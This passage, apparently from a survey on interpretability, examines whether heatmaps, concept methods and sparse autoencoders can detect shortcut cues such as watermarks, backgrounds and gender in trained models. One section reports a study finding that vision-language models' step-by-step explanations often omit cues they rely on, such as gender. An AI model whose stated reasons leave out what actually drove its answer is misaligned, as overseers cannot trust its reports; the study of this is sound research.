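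These edits prove, without any heatmap, that the classifier relied on the tag. The neural network served as a partial control, since it hardly used the tag and LRP did not highlight the tag there. But the two models also differed in design, and LRP may behave differently on each design. A closer control would have been a second Fisher vector classifier, trained on pictures in which the tag was no more common with horses than without them.

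Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups heatmaps by similarity, so that nobody has to inspect thousands of them. It sorted the horse pictures into four groups: horse and rider, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The program also exposed a shortcut the researchers had missed when reading heatmaps by eye. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make images square, which was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

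In both discoveries, researchers suspected the cue from a heatmap and confirmed it with an edit. Some later papers give the heatmap more weight. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that a single test image can be enough to detect such misbehaviour. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained another neural network on PASCAL VOC, found the watermark highlighted in a picture of a horse, and took this as confirmation that the network used it. That inference is risky, because the network that Lapuschkin and colleagues fine-tuned on the same photographs barely responded to the watermark. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also overstates the watermark's effect, crediting it with almost perfect recognition of horses, although about four-fifths of the horse pictures had no watermark.

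### One watermark, three kinds of training

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, supplied the missing control. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset with a translucent logo near the top of some images:

- Tied to the class: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark.
- Balanced: half of each class has it.
- Absent: no image has it.

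They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights. The table shows the models' average AUROC (also called AUC) for telling dogs from cats, where 0.5 is chance.

| Watermark in training | Test: tied to the class | Test: balanced | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
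| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The models in the first row did best while the watermark predicted the class, but their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer did. The animals were equally hard to recognise in both tests, so these models must have relied on the watermark.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and produced heatmaps with five methods. They used integrated gradients, two variants of LRP, Gradient SHAP (which averages gradients over random starting points to approximate Shapley values) and deconvolution (an early method that runs a network's operations in reverse). For comparison, they also applied a Laplace filter, which finds edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours and involves no model at all. The score for a heatmap was

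score = average importance of the watermark's pixels / average importance of all pixels

A score of 1 means that the watermark gets no special attention. These are the average scores for dogs with the watermark:

| Method | Tied to the class | Balanced | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
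| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |

The edge filter scored 1.58 on the same pictures. Without the watermark, the same region scored between 0.97 and 1.24 for every method and kind of training. Every method therefore highlighted the watermark in every model, and the highest scores came from models that had never seen it before.

Clark and colleagues summarise this with R², the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains. Whether the test image had a watermark explained at least 45% for every method, while whether the watermark had been tied to the class or balanced in training explained at most 3%. Including the models trained without watermarks raises the share explained by the kind of training to between 8% and 31%, largely because those models scored so high. The paper concludes that heatmaps depend mainly on how conspicuous a feature is and little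 on what the model learned.

The 3% figure makes the methods look slightly worse than they are. Half the images in that calculation had no watermark, and the large gap between images with and without one hides smaller differences. Based on the published means and standard errors, the kind of training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation among watermarked images alone. All five methods also gave the watermark more importance when it had been tied to the class than when it had been balanced. But a user with only one model has no other score to compare, and could take even the balanced models' integrated gradients score of 1.64 as evidence that the model had learned to use the watermark.

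### Useful to the model, useless as a predictor

It seems obvious that a heatmap is wrong to highlight a watermark that has nothing to do with the class. But a model can have good reason to use a feature that says nothing about the label on its own. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain it with two features. Let the label z be +1 or −1 and let η be random noise:

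x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The first feature contains the label blurred by noise. The second contains only the noise, so it cannot predict the label better than guessing. Subtracting it from the first, however, recovers the label exactly:

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = z

| Label z | Noise η | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

In the second row, x₁ is positive, so a classifier that used only x₁ would get the label wrong. The best classifier gives x₂ a weight of −1, and a gradient heatmap would correctly show that weight. In a photograph, a model might use the background to estimate how strong the light was and correct the brightness of the object. It might use a translucent watermark in a similar way if it learned to subtract the watermark from the fur underneath.

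Wilming and colleagues count any importance given to x₂ as a mistake, because they require an important feature to be statistically associated with the label. Scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output meets this requirement. In the example, the output equals z, which is independent of the noise, so x₂ gets a score of zero. That score correctly reflects that x₂ is not associated with the label, but the model still uses x₂, as the gradient correctly shows.

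*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction between two versions of Shapley values. Chen and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to train a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years. The version that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index no importance. The version that preserves them gave it some, because it is correlated with features the model used. Chen and colleagues recommend the first version for a loan applicant who wants to know how to change a bank's decision, and the second for a biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug.

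Someone looking for a shortcut needs to know both things:

| | Cue predicts the label | Cue does not predict the label |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the cue | Shortcut, if the cue lies outside the task | Suppressor, or an unfamiliar feature that disturbs the model |
| Model does not use the cue | Unused artifact | Irrelevant feature |

Edits show which row a cue belongs in, and counting labels in the dataset shows which column. Even a perfect heatmap would show only the row.

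Benchmarks often blur this distinction. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds and tested 16 attribution methods on networks trained to classify the images. Popular methods often picked out the blocks no better than edge filters or random scores. This is a poor result for locating informative pixels. But where neighbouring background pixels share the same noise, a network can use the surroundings to clean up the block, and the benchmark marks a heatmap wrong for correctly showing this. Where the noise is independent, the surroundings don't help, so highlighting them is harder to justify. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LRP and LIME all highlight suppressors in linear data, and notes that this is expected of methods such as LIME that interpret a model's weights.

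A newer benchmark has the same weakness. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) puts geometric shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes and treats any importance on the background as an error, because the background does not predict the shape. But the background may still help a network find the shape's outline.

### Were the watermark heatmaps wrong?

The heatmaps may have been partly right for the models that had never seen a watermark. These models' AUROC dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 or 0.87 when watermarks appeared in the test images, so the watermark changed their output on some pictures. They therefore relied on it to some extent, under the definition of reliance used for counterfactual edits, but they had no shortcut because they had learned no rule about watermarks. A developer could correctly conclude from the heatmap that the watermark affects the output, but not that the model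 learned to use it from the training data.

A direct test would compare each heatmap with the change in the model's output when the watermark is added to that image. Clark and colleagues had the image pairs for this test but report AUROC and importance scores instead, so we cannot tell from their main experiment whether a heatmap highlights the watermark because the model is sensitive to it or for reasons unrelated to the model.

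They also took the absolute values of the pixel scores before averaging, which may hide a difference between the models. Suppose the watermark had only two pixels. In a model with the shortcut, both might count towards "dog", with scores of +3 and +3. In a model that the watermark merely interferes with, the scores might be +3 and −3. The absolute values are identical, but the sums are 6 and 0, so signed scores might distinguish the models better.

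In a follow-up experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, and retrained the models. The pictures looked the same, and the models relied on the watermark as much as before. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.78 when the watermark stopped predicting the class. Yet Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark region less importance when the bright watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same, except in the models trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the region more importance when the watermark was present.

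The baseline may explain this result for integrated gradients, because a pixel's score scales with its distance from the baseline, which is zero by default. Image files usually store white as a high value, so a bright watermark is far from zero and can receive a high score. When the encoding is reversed, the watermark is close to zero and receives almost no score, even if the model depends on it heavily. A user who kept the default baseline could therefore miss a real shortcut because of how the file stores white.

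A second study used pictures of animals and vehicles in which lightness was tied to the class. The AUROC of models trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. With four of the five methods, the importance given to lightness depended mostly on the brightness of the test image, regardless of what the model had learned. Deconvolution did better, giving lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened images, but only for the models that had learned to use it.

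All of this evidence comes from small networks and default settings, and the five methods work backward from the output to the pixels. Methods that hide parts of an image and record how the output changes might do better.

### Planted cues in chest X-rays

One such method did do well in a medical test. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added one of three cues (a hospital tag in a corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area at the bottom) to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The classifiers' scores on test images with the same cue rose with this share and were almost perfect at 100%.

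The main measure was the share of the cue's pixels that a method ranked among the 10% most important in the image. SHAP, in a version that hides and reveals whole patches of the image, did best among the methods applied to an ordinary network. It was very good at finding the tag but struggled with the thin lines, which its patches did not fit. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to produce its own heatmaps, had the most balanced results. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, highlighted the cues about equally whether or not the training data had contained them.

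Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking ordinary networks, and their results suggest that the watermark experiment understates how well heatmaps work in general. But their test was easier than that experiment. They scored only images in which adding or removing the cue flipped the prediction, and their main measure did not penalise highlighting elsewhere in the image.

This choice of images also weakens the control. Sun and colleagues expect a perfect method to score zero on the model trained without the cue. But if they applied the same filter to that model, they scored it only on images where the cue had changed its prediction, and a correct heatmap should show some effect on those images. These were probably borderline cases, where a small change can flip the prediction, so the right score is above zero by an unknown amount. The flat scores of Guided Backpropagation are suspicious,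 but they are not clear proof of false alarms.

### Traffic signs in town and country

A model may also use the background for a good reason. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, rendered six artificial datasets with 82 kinds of German traffic sign. In three datasets, signs stood in their most likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the surroundings were random. The three datasets in each group differed in how much the camera angle varied.

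They trained three networks on each dataset and measured what share of the importance fell on the sign. With the camera facing the sign directly, the results were:

| Network | SHAP, random surroundings | SHAP, likely surroundings | GradCAM, random surroundings | GradCAM, likely surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
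| ResNet-50 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

If a network uses the surroundings, less of the importance should fall on the sign. Across all camera settings, the expected difference appeared in eight of nine comparisons with SHAP and seven with GradCAM. The SHAP differences in the expected direction were small, at most 0.026, but this may be accurate because the networks hardly needed the surroundings. ConvNeXt-Small, trained on likely surroundings, scored 99.89% on similar images and 99.80% on images with random surroundings. Each heatmap figure comes from a single training run, so the confidence intervals cover variation between images but not between runs.

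The figures would be misleading without a comparison. For ConvNeXt-Small, SHAP assigned a third of the importance to areas outside the sign even when the surroundings were random. According to GradCAM, ConvNeXt-Small also relied on the background far more than ResNet-50 did, whichever dataset it was trained on.

The shape of the signs mattered more than their surroundings. Sielemann and colleagues trained other networks on signs of only one shape, so the outline no longer helped to tell them apart. For ConvNeXt-Small and triangular signs, the share on the sign rose from 0.583 to 0.657, an increase almost three times the largest effect of the surroundings under SHAP. Part of the increase may be due to the easier task, which had 25 kinds of sign instead of 82. Still, a network has to use the area just outside a sign to detect its outline, so a rule that treats all attention to the background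 as a fault would penalise legitimate use of the sign's shape.

### Choosing a control model

Any test of a heatmap method on a known cue should therefore include a control model that does not use the cue. The control should have the same architecture and training procedure as the model under study, and researchers should run the method on both models with the same images and settings. BAM's comparison of object and scene models follows this principle, and a later study by Adebayo and colleagues separately measures false alarms.

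The control model should be trained on data in which the cue appears equally often in every class. A model trained without the cue may react to its novelty. In the watermark experiment, integrated gradients scored 1.80 for the models with the shortcut and 2.31 for those trained without watermarks. Someone who used the models trained without watermarks as the control would conclude that the shortcut models relied on the watermark less than normal. Compared with the balanced models, which scored 1.64, the shortcut models correctly appear to rely on it more.

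Even after balanced training, the control may still use the cue as a suppressor, so researchers should check that its output stays about the same when they add the cue to test images or remove it.

They also need many images. With integrated gradients, a random image of a watermarked dog would score higher in the shortcut models than another such image would in the balanced models only about 70% of the time, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed. These scores are already averages over five networks, so a single heatmap from one network would be even less reliable. An edge filter provides a simple second check, since a method that highlights the cue no more than the filter does may be responding only to how visible the cue is.

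For a natural artifact like the source tag, researchers can build the control by pasting the tag onto random pictures from every class and retraining. Backgrounds are harder to rearrange convincingly, and retraining a large model may cost too much. In those cases, developers who already suspect a cue should edit it directly and use heatmaps mainly to find other cues to test.

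## Can concept-based methods name a background cue?

Concept methods can usually name the water and forest backgrounds in Waterbirds, but they do much worse on a cue that is spread over the whole image. A heatmap can at best show that a model uses the area around a bird, not whether it responds to water, the colour blue or an open horizon. Concept methods are meant to name that feature. Some of their published scores on Waterbirds are perfect, but those scores measure performance on an easier task than naming the cue a model relies on.

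### Testing a suspected concept

The best-known concept method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find out whether a bird classifier uses water, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Collect photographs of water and a second set of random photographs. In one case, 30 photographs per concept were enough.
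2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards water.
3. For each photograph x of a waterbird, check whether the model's score for "waterbird" rises when the activations move slightly along v. If f(x) stands for the activations and h for the class score, the rate of change is

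   S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

4. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of waterbird photographs with S(x) > 0.
5. Repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

If the class score rises for 90 of 100 waterbirds, the TCAV score is 0.9. TCAV counts only the direction of each change, so the score would be the same whether water barely affected the model or determined nearly every prediction.

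The fifth step is necessary because any set of photographs, even a random one, yields some direction. In one network, the test rejected a high score for "dotted" as a concept for zebras. But passing the test does not guarantee that a direction represents what its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, pinstripes came first. Similarly, photographs of water might produce a direction for the color blue.

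They also tested TCAV on networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption at the bottom. The caption named the object, but in some training sets a share of the captions were random words. They then tested each network on pictures without captions and used its accuracy as an approximate measure of how much it used the picture. TCAV's scores followed this measure closely. Fifty crowd workers who saw heatmaps for the same task picked the more important cue only 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. As with Adebayo and colleagues' empty backgrounds, though, accuracy without captions shows only what a network can use.

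TCAV can check a suspicion about water, but someone has to have the suspicion first. Newer methods try to do without it.

### Starting from the model's mistakes

Researchers often test these newer methods on Waterbirds and on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. In the usual task, a model decides whether a person is blond. Few of the blond people are men, so gender predicts the label. A standard test set contains 180 blond men and 9,767 women who are not blond. With ordinary training, a model gets about 95% of the faces right on average but only 48% in its worst combination of hair colour and gender. The link between gender and hair colour is a natural artifact, and nobody can change a person's gender in a photograph as cleanly as Sagawa and colleagues changed the background behind a bird.

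Bias-to-Text, which a different group presented in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023), looks for words that describe a model's errors. A captioning program describes every image of a class that the model got wrong, and a second program extracts up to 20 keywords from the captions. CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in the same mathematical space, then scores each keyword:

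score = average similarity to misclassified images − average similarity to correctly classified images

A word such as "bird" fits both groups and scores near zero. These were the top two keywords for each class:

| Class (accuracy) | Keyword | Score | Accuracy on matching images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird (75.6%) | forest | 2.12 | 61.5% |
| | woods | 1.94 | 62.5% |
| Landbird (89.9%) | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% |
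| | beach | 2.83 | 74.7% |
| Blond (86.0%) | man | 1.22 | 38.2% |
| | player | 0.42 | 27.8% |
| Not blond (97.2%) | model | 0.50 | 96.9% |
| | favorite outfit | 0.34 | 94.8% |

The keywords describe cases where the model fails, so a reader has to infer the opposite cue. "Forest" suggests that the model associates waterbirds with water. For people who are not blond, no keyword with a positive score refers to gender.

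Kim and colleagues support the score by reporting a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the model's accuracy on images that resemble the keyword. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score and the accuracy are both calculated from the same CLIP similarities and the same right and wrong answers.

The comparison with a less biased model is more useful. After training that focuses on the worst-performing group, "man" and "bamboo" disappeared from the keywords, and the score for "beach" fell from 2.45 to 1.15. "Forest" fell only from 2.27 to 1.97, although such training raises accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group from about 63% to 90%. The score is a poor measure of how strongly a model relies on a cue because it depends on which images the model gets wrong, not on how many.

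Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, also start from mistakes but look inside the network. They cut images into patches and approximate the patches' activations as combinations of ten concept vectors, none of which can have a negative weight. For each misclassified image with activations a, they take one step that reduces the model's error L:

a′ = a − d∇L(a)

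They then check which concepts the correction added or removed. If the model relies on water to recognise waterbirds, correcting a missed waterbird in a forest should add a "sea" concept, and correcting a landbird over the sea that was labelled a waterbird should remove that concept. Concepts for the bird itself should change less, because the missed waterbird already has a waterbird's features, though this might not hold if, say, branches hide much of the bird.

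The bias score averages how consistently a concept appears in the first kind of correction and how consistently it disappears in the second. A concept with a score above 0.55 counts as a suspected bias, and an image classifier suggests names for its patches. On Waterbirds, the classifier suggested "bamboo" for one landbird concept and "wave" and "sea" for a waterbird concept.

Vitry and colleagues checked the flagged concepts by removing them from the activations. Accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. The flagged concepts therefore affect the model's decisions.

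The method also raises false alarms. On handwritten digits with no link between digit and colour, it still flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per model, depending on the images used for the check. The paper concludes that the method does not invent biases, since these concepts had almost no correlation with colour. But a user without colour labels would see only the flagged concepts and could not check that correlation.

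### When no mistake reveals the cue

Both methods fail if the available images contain no exceptions to the artifact. For example, if every waterbird in the test set is on water, a model can rely on the water without making mistakes that reveal this.

CUBIC, a method from Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues (2025), avoids this problem by testing phrases instead of images. It applies to a linear classifier trained on top of CLIP's image features. Because CLIP represents text in the same space, the classifier's boundary also divides phrases. CUBIC compares CLIP's representation of "bird" with its representation of "bird" combined with a concept such as "bamboo forest". If n is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, the score is

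cos α = n · (shift caused by the concept) / (length of the shift)

A concept's score is positive if it pushes "bird" towards one class and negative if it pushes "bird" towards the other. CUBIC ranks about 160,000 phrases taken from image captions, and a language model removes those that belong to the task. The strongest phrases on Waterbirds included "yellow forest" (−0.190) and "presidential yacht" (0.164).

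CUBIC's score ranks models well by their reliance on one cue. Across Waterbirds models trained with different links between bird and background, its rank correlation with the measured bias was 0.99. But users can't tell from a score near zero whether a model is biased. Two models trained with no link between water and either class scored 0.033 and 0.045 for water. Another scored −0.002, although water shifted its accuracy by 11.4 points towards one class. A user with only one model could therefore get a false alarm or miss a real bias, so CUBIC needs a control model, as heatmaps do.

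*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) analyzes the dataset instead of the trained classifier. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations of ImageNet photographs and uses GPT-4o to describe each resulting feature. To decide whether a feature belongs to a class, it uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches the class name when the part where the feature is active is hidden, and again when only that part is shown. A shell should affect the match with "sea turtle" much more than a beach does. If a feature doesn't belong to a class but is unusually strong in its images, *ConceptScope* labels it a bias. By its count, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches.

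This can reveal an artifact before anyone trains a model, but not whether a given model relies on it. CUBIC and the gradient method use the model's internals, while Bias-to-Text uses only its outputs.

### What counts as naming the cue

The published scores measure different things, so they cannot rank the methods against each other. The first three rows come from Méndez and colleagues.

| Method | What the score measures | Waterbirds | CelebA |
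|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-to-Text | Correct cue ranked first / in the top five | 33.3% / 62.5% | 4.4% / 14.5% |
| CUBIC | Same | 29.2% / 70.8% | 21.3% / 37.3% |
| CUBIC with a list of candidates | Same | 100% / – | 31.1% / 73.1% |
| ConceptScope | Share of ten retrieved images that show the cue | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient method | Average correlation between flagged concepts and the cue | 0.389 | 0.163 |

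CUBIC scored perfectly on Waterbirds when given a list of only two candidates, water and forest. The correct answer is always in the top two, so the paper reports only first place. Getting first place right only requires matching two backgrounds to two kinds of bird, which an earlier method also did perfectly. Without the list, CUBIC ranked the correct background first less than a third of the time.

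The differences on Waterbirds are also tiny. The test used 12 models and asked for one cue in each direction, which gives 24 answers. The percentages correspond to 8 correct first choices for Bias-to-Text and 7 for CUBIC.

CelebA gives a clearer comparison, but not on the usual blond-hair task. Méndez and colleagues used 20 of its attributes as both targets and cues and built more than 4,000 datasets with different correlations. Given a list of 19 possible cues, CUBIC ranked the correct one first 31.1% of the time, well above the 5% or so expected from guessing. Bias-to-Text scored 4.4% without a list, partly because some of the datasets contained no exceptions to the artifact, so the model's errors could not reveal it. This low score doesn't contradict the finding that Bias-to-Text produces "man" for blond hair.

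*ConceptScope*'s 100% score measures retrieval. For each class, the method finds the ten test images in which a suspected cue is most active, and the score is the share that contain the cue. On Waterbirds, choosing images at random would score about 50%. A good water detector could score 100% even if it had no name and the classifier ignored water. Two of the three methods that Choi and Lim used for comparison also scored 100% on both datasets. On NICO++, which has more kinds of scene, *ConceptScope* scored 73% to 74% and the others scored between 24% and 67%.

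The gradient method's correlation of 0.389 is more modest but more informative, because it compares each flagged concept with labels for the background. Unflagged concepts averaged 0.154. Statistical significance hardly distinguishes the two groups, since the paper reports that 97.7% of the correlations for flagged concepts were significant, as were 79.0% of those for unflagged concepts.

Researchers have also adjusted some methods to these datasets. For photographs, Vitry and colleagues chose their patch size and number of concepts by checking which settings recovered the known backgrounds in Waterbirds. They then used the same settings on CelebA, a fairer test, and got much weaker results. Méndez and colleagues compared different wordings and sources of phrases on CelebA and reported the best combination as their main result. Its accuracy was 21.25%, against 16.99% to 20.58% for the alternatives,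 so the choice probably inflated the result only slightly.

Bias-to-Text, CUBIC and *ConceptScope* all depend on CLIP, which represents forests and oceans well. When Kim and colleagues tried their captioning program on chest X-rays, it produced descriptions such as "broken nose". A high score for naming bird backgrounds is therefore little evidence that these methods could name a hospital tag.

### Why gender is harder to name

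A patch of sea is easy to recognise, but a patch of a face rarely shows gender by itself. On CelebA, the concepts flagged by the gradient method included lips, eyes, foreheads and dark backgrounds. For the blond class, the suggested names were "human hair", "hair" and "body hair", so a user would probably conclude that the model was correctly relying on hair. Removing the flagged concepts raised accuracy in the worst group from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing random concepts gave 45.4%, with an error margin of 17.9 points, so the benefit may not be specific to the flagged concepts.

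Bias-to-Text does better here because a caption describes the whole person, but "man" may not be exactly what the model uses. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared heatmaps for CelebA attributes. The heatmap for the label "male" covered mainly the eyes, eyebrows and mouth. When they weakened the correlation between "male" and blond hair in the training data, the overlap between the two heatmaps stayed about the same, whereas the same change for wavy hair reduced the overlap. They suggest that an unlabelled feature connects blond hair with gender in the images.

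Hair length is one possibility. A scorer who accepts only "gender" would then count a correct report of "long hair" as a false alarm. But the heatmap evidence for this is uncertain. Serianni and colleagues acknowledge that two heatmaps can overlap even if the model uses different features for each label, because those features are in the same place. They also cite earlier work showing that several CelebA attributes have inconsistent labels.

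### What vision-language models give as their reasons

A model that generates text might name the cue in its own explanation. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested this in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* by asking 12 vision-language models to reason step by step about Waterbirds and CelebA images. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each explanation gave the known cue as a reason for the answer.

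On Waterbirds, the models cited the environment in 41% to 94% of their explanations, depending on the model. On CelebA, eleven models never gave gender as a reason for their answer about hair colour, and the twelfth did so about 1% of the time. Many mentioned the person's gender, but not as a reason. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models cite a cue when relying on it sounds reasonable, as it does with a bird's habitat.

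On CelebA, some models may have left gender out simply because they hardly used it. Eleven of the twelve models were only 2 to 10 points more accurate when gender agreed with the usual hair colour than when it did not, and the twelfth was 4 points less accurate. Part of the gap could also come from harder photographs, since the two groups contained different people.

On Waterbirds, the gaps were often much larger, but they did not match how often models cited the environment:

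| Model | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, unusual background | Cited the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-R1 | 93% | 29% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 97% | 49% | 41% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% |

Llama lost 48 points on unusual backgrounds but cited the environment least often of the 12 models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 7 points and cited it far more often. So a stated reason can suggest a cue to test, but how often a model cites a cue is a poor measure of how much it relies on it. To find out whether the models' stated reasons on CelebA left out a real influence, researchers would need pairs of photographs that differ in the person's apparent gender but not in their hair.

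## Do sparse autoencoders isolate known shortcuts in language models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) isolated a known shortcut in one well-known experiment on a very small language model, where researchers removed most of a classifier's reliance on gender by switching off 55 features. An automated version of the test gives much lower scores on a larger model, and a 2026 audit found that the score is a poor guide to SAE quality. In both tests, the cue was already known to be gender when the features were chosen.

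### Professors and nurses

A single word in a text often reveals a person's gender, so gender is a convenient cue for testing tools on language models. Bias in Bios contains professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender, and the task is to identify the profession. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

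The classifier was linear and trained on the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. On the balanced set, it identified the right profession 61.9% of the time. Marks and colleagues also scored the same answers against gender, counting "professor" as right for any man and "nurse" as right for any woman, and found that 87.4% were right.

The second figure shows how much the classifier favoured biographies that fit the pattern in its training data. Let c be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and d its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. With four groups of equal size,

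agreement with gender = (c + 1 − d) / 2

so the gap c − d is twice the agreement with gender, minus 1. Here it is 75 points. The classifier got about 99% of the biographies right when they fit the pattern and about 25% when they did not.

### Reading the features and switching them off

To remove this bias, Marks and colleagues used a procedure they call SHIFT:

1. List the features the classifier uses. The researchers trained SAEs on several parts of every layer of Pythia-70M. A feature's effect is the change in the classifier's error m when the feature is set to zero:

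   effect = m(feature set to zero) − m(original)

Testing every feature separately would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated each feature's effect with a version of integrated gradients. They kept the 67 features whose estimated effects were large enough.

2. Read the features. For each one, a person looks at the texts that activate it most and at the words whose probability changes most when it is off, then decides whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant. One of these responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. A feature they kept responded to "RN" and "nurse".

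3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.

4. If necessary, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data. With most of the information about gender gone, the best remaining way to predict the label is from the profession.

The table compares SHIFT with several alternatives on the balanced set. The gaps follow from the formula above.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst group | Gap (points) |
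|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 75 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 8 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 4 |
| Switching off 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 9 |
| Switching off 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 46 |
| Classifier based on task keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 20 |
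| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | −1 |

With retraining, SHIFT was as accurate overall as a classifier trained on balanced data. Even without retraining, choosing features by reading them worked as well on average as choosing them with gender labels. The comparison of the two methods' worst-group accuracies is less trustworthy. If the four groups were equal in size, the other figures in the row with the 62.9% worst-group accuracy would require another group's accuracy to exceed 100%.

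A keyword classifier that compares each biography with 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", achieved about 80% of the improvement that SHIFT made without retraining. It needs neither an SAE nor gender labels, so much of SHIFT's benefit may come from a person specifying what the task is about.

Gender may also be an unusually easy cue to read. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate how understandable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. For the biographies, the most important features averaged 81.5 and the most important neurons averaged 36.0. Random features averaged 52.8. Marks and colleagues also tried to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could not interpret them.

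### Tracing the shortcut through the network

Marks and colleagues also estimated how strongly the features affect one another. This gives a *circuit*, a map of the features that lead from the words of a biography to the classifier's answer. Many features in the circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, and a few respond to nursing or science and academia.

They tested their method for finding circuits on grammar, where the model has to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They kept only the features in the circuit, fixed everything else at its average value, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The comparison favours the features, because each error term contains everything that an SAE failed to capture in one part of the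 model, which can be a lot. When they removed the error terms from the main pathway between layers, performance fell sharply.

Eshuijs and colleagues' 2025 study of planted actor names traced a shortcut through GPT-2's attention heads instead of using sparse autoencoders. Heads can show where information about a name travels, but one head may carry both gender and profession, so removing only gender requires smaller units.

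### Turning the procedure into a score

SHIFT requires a person to read dozens of features, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight tests for SAEs, replaces the person with a program. The program trains a second classifier to predict gender, finds the features that contribute most to its predictions, and switches off a fixed number of them, from 5 to 500. It does this for four pairs of professions, such as surgeons and psychologists, and for four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where the cue is the review's sentiment instead of gender.

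The result is the Spurious Correlation Removal score:

score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (unbiased accuracy − accuracy before)

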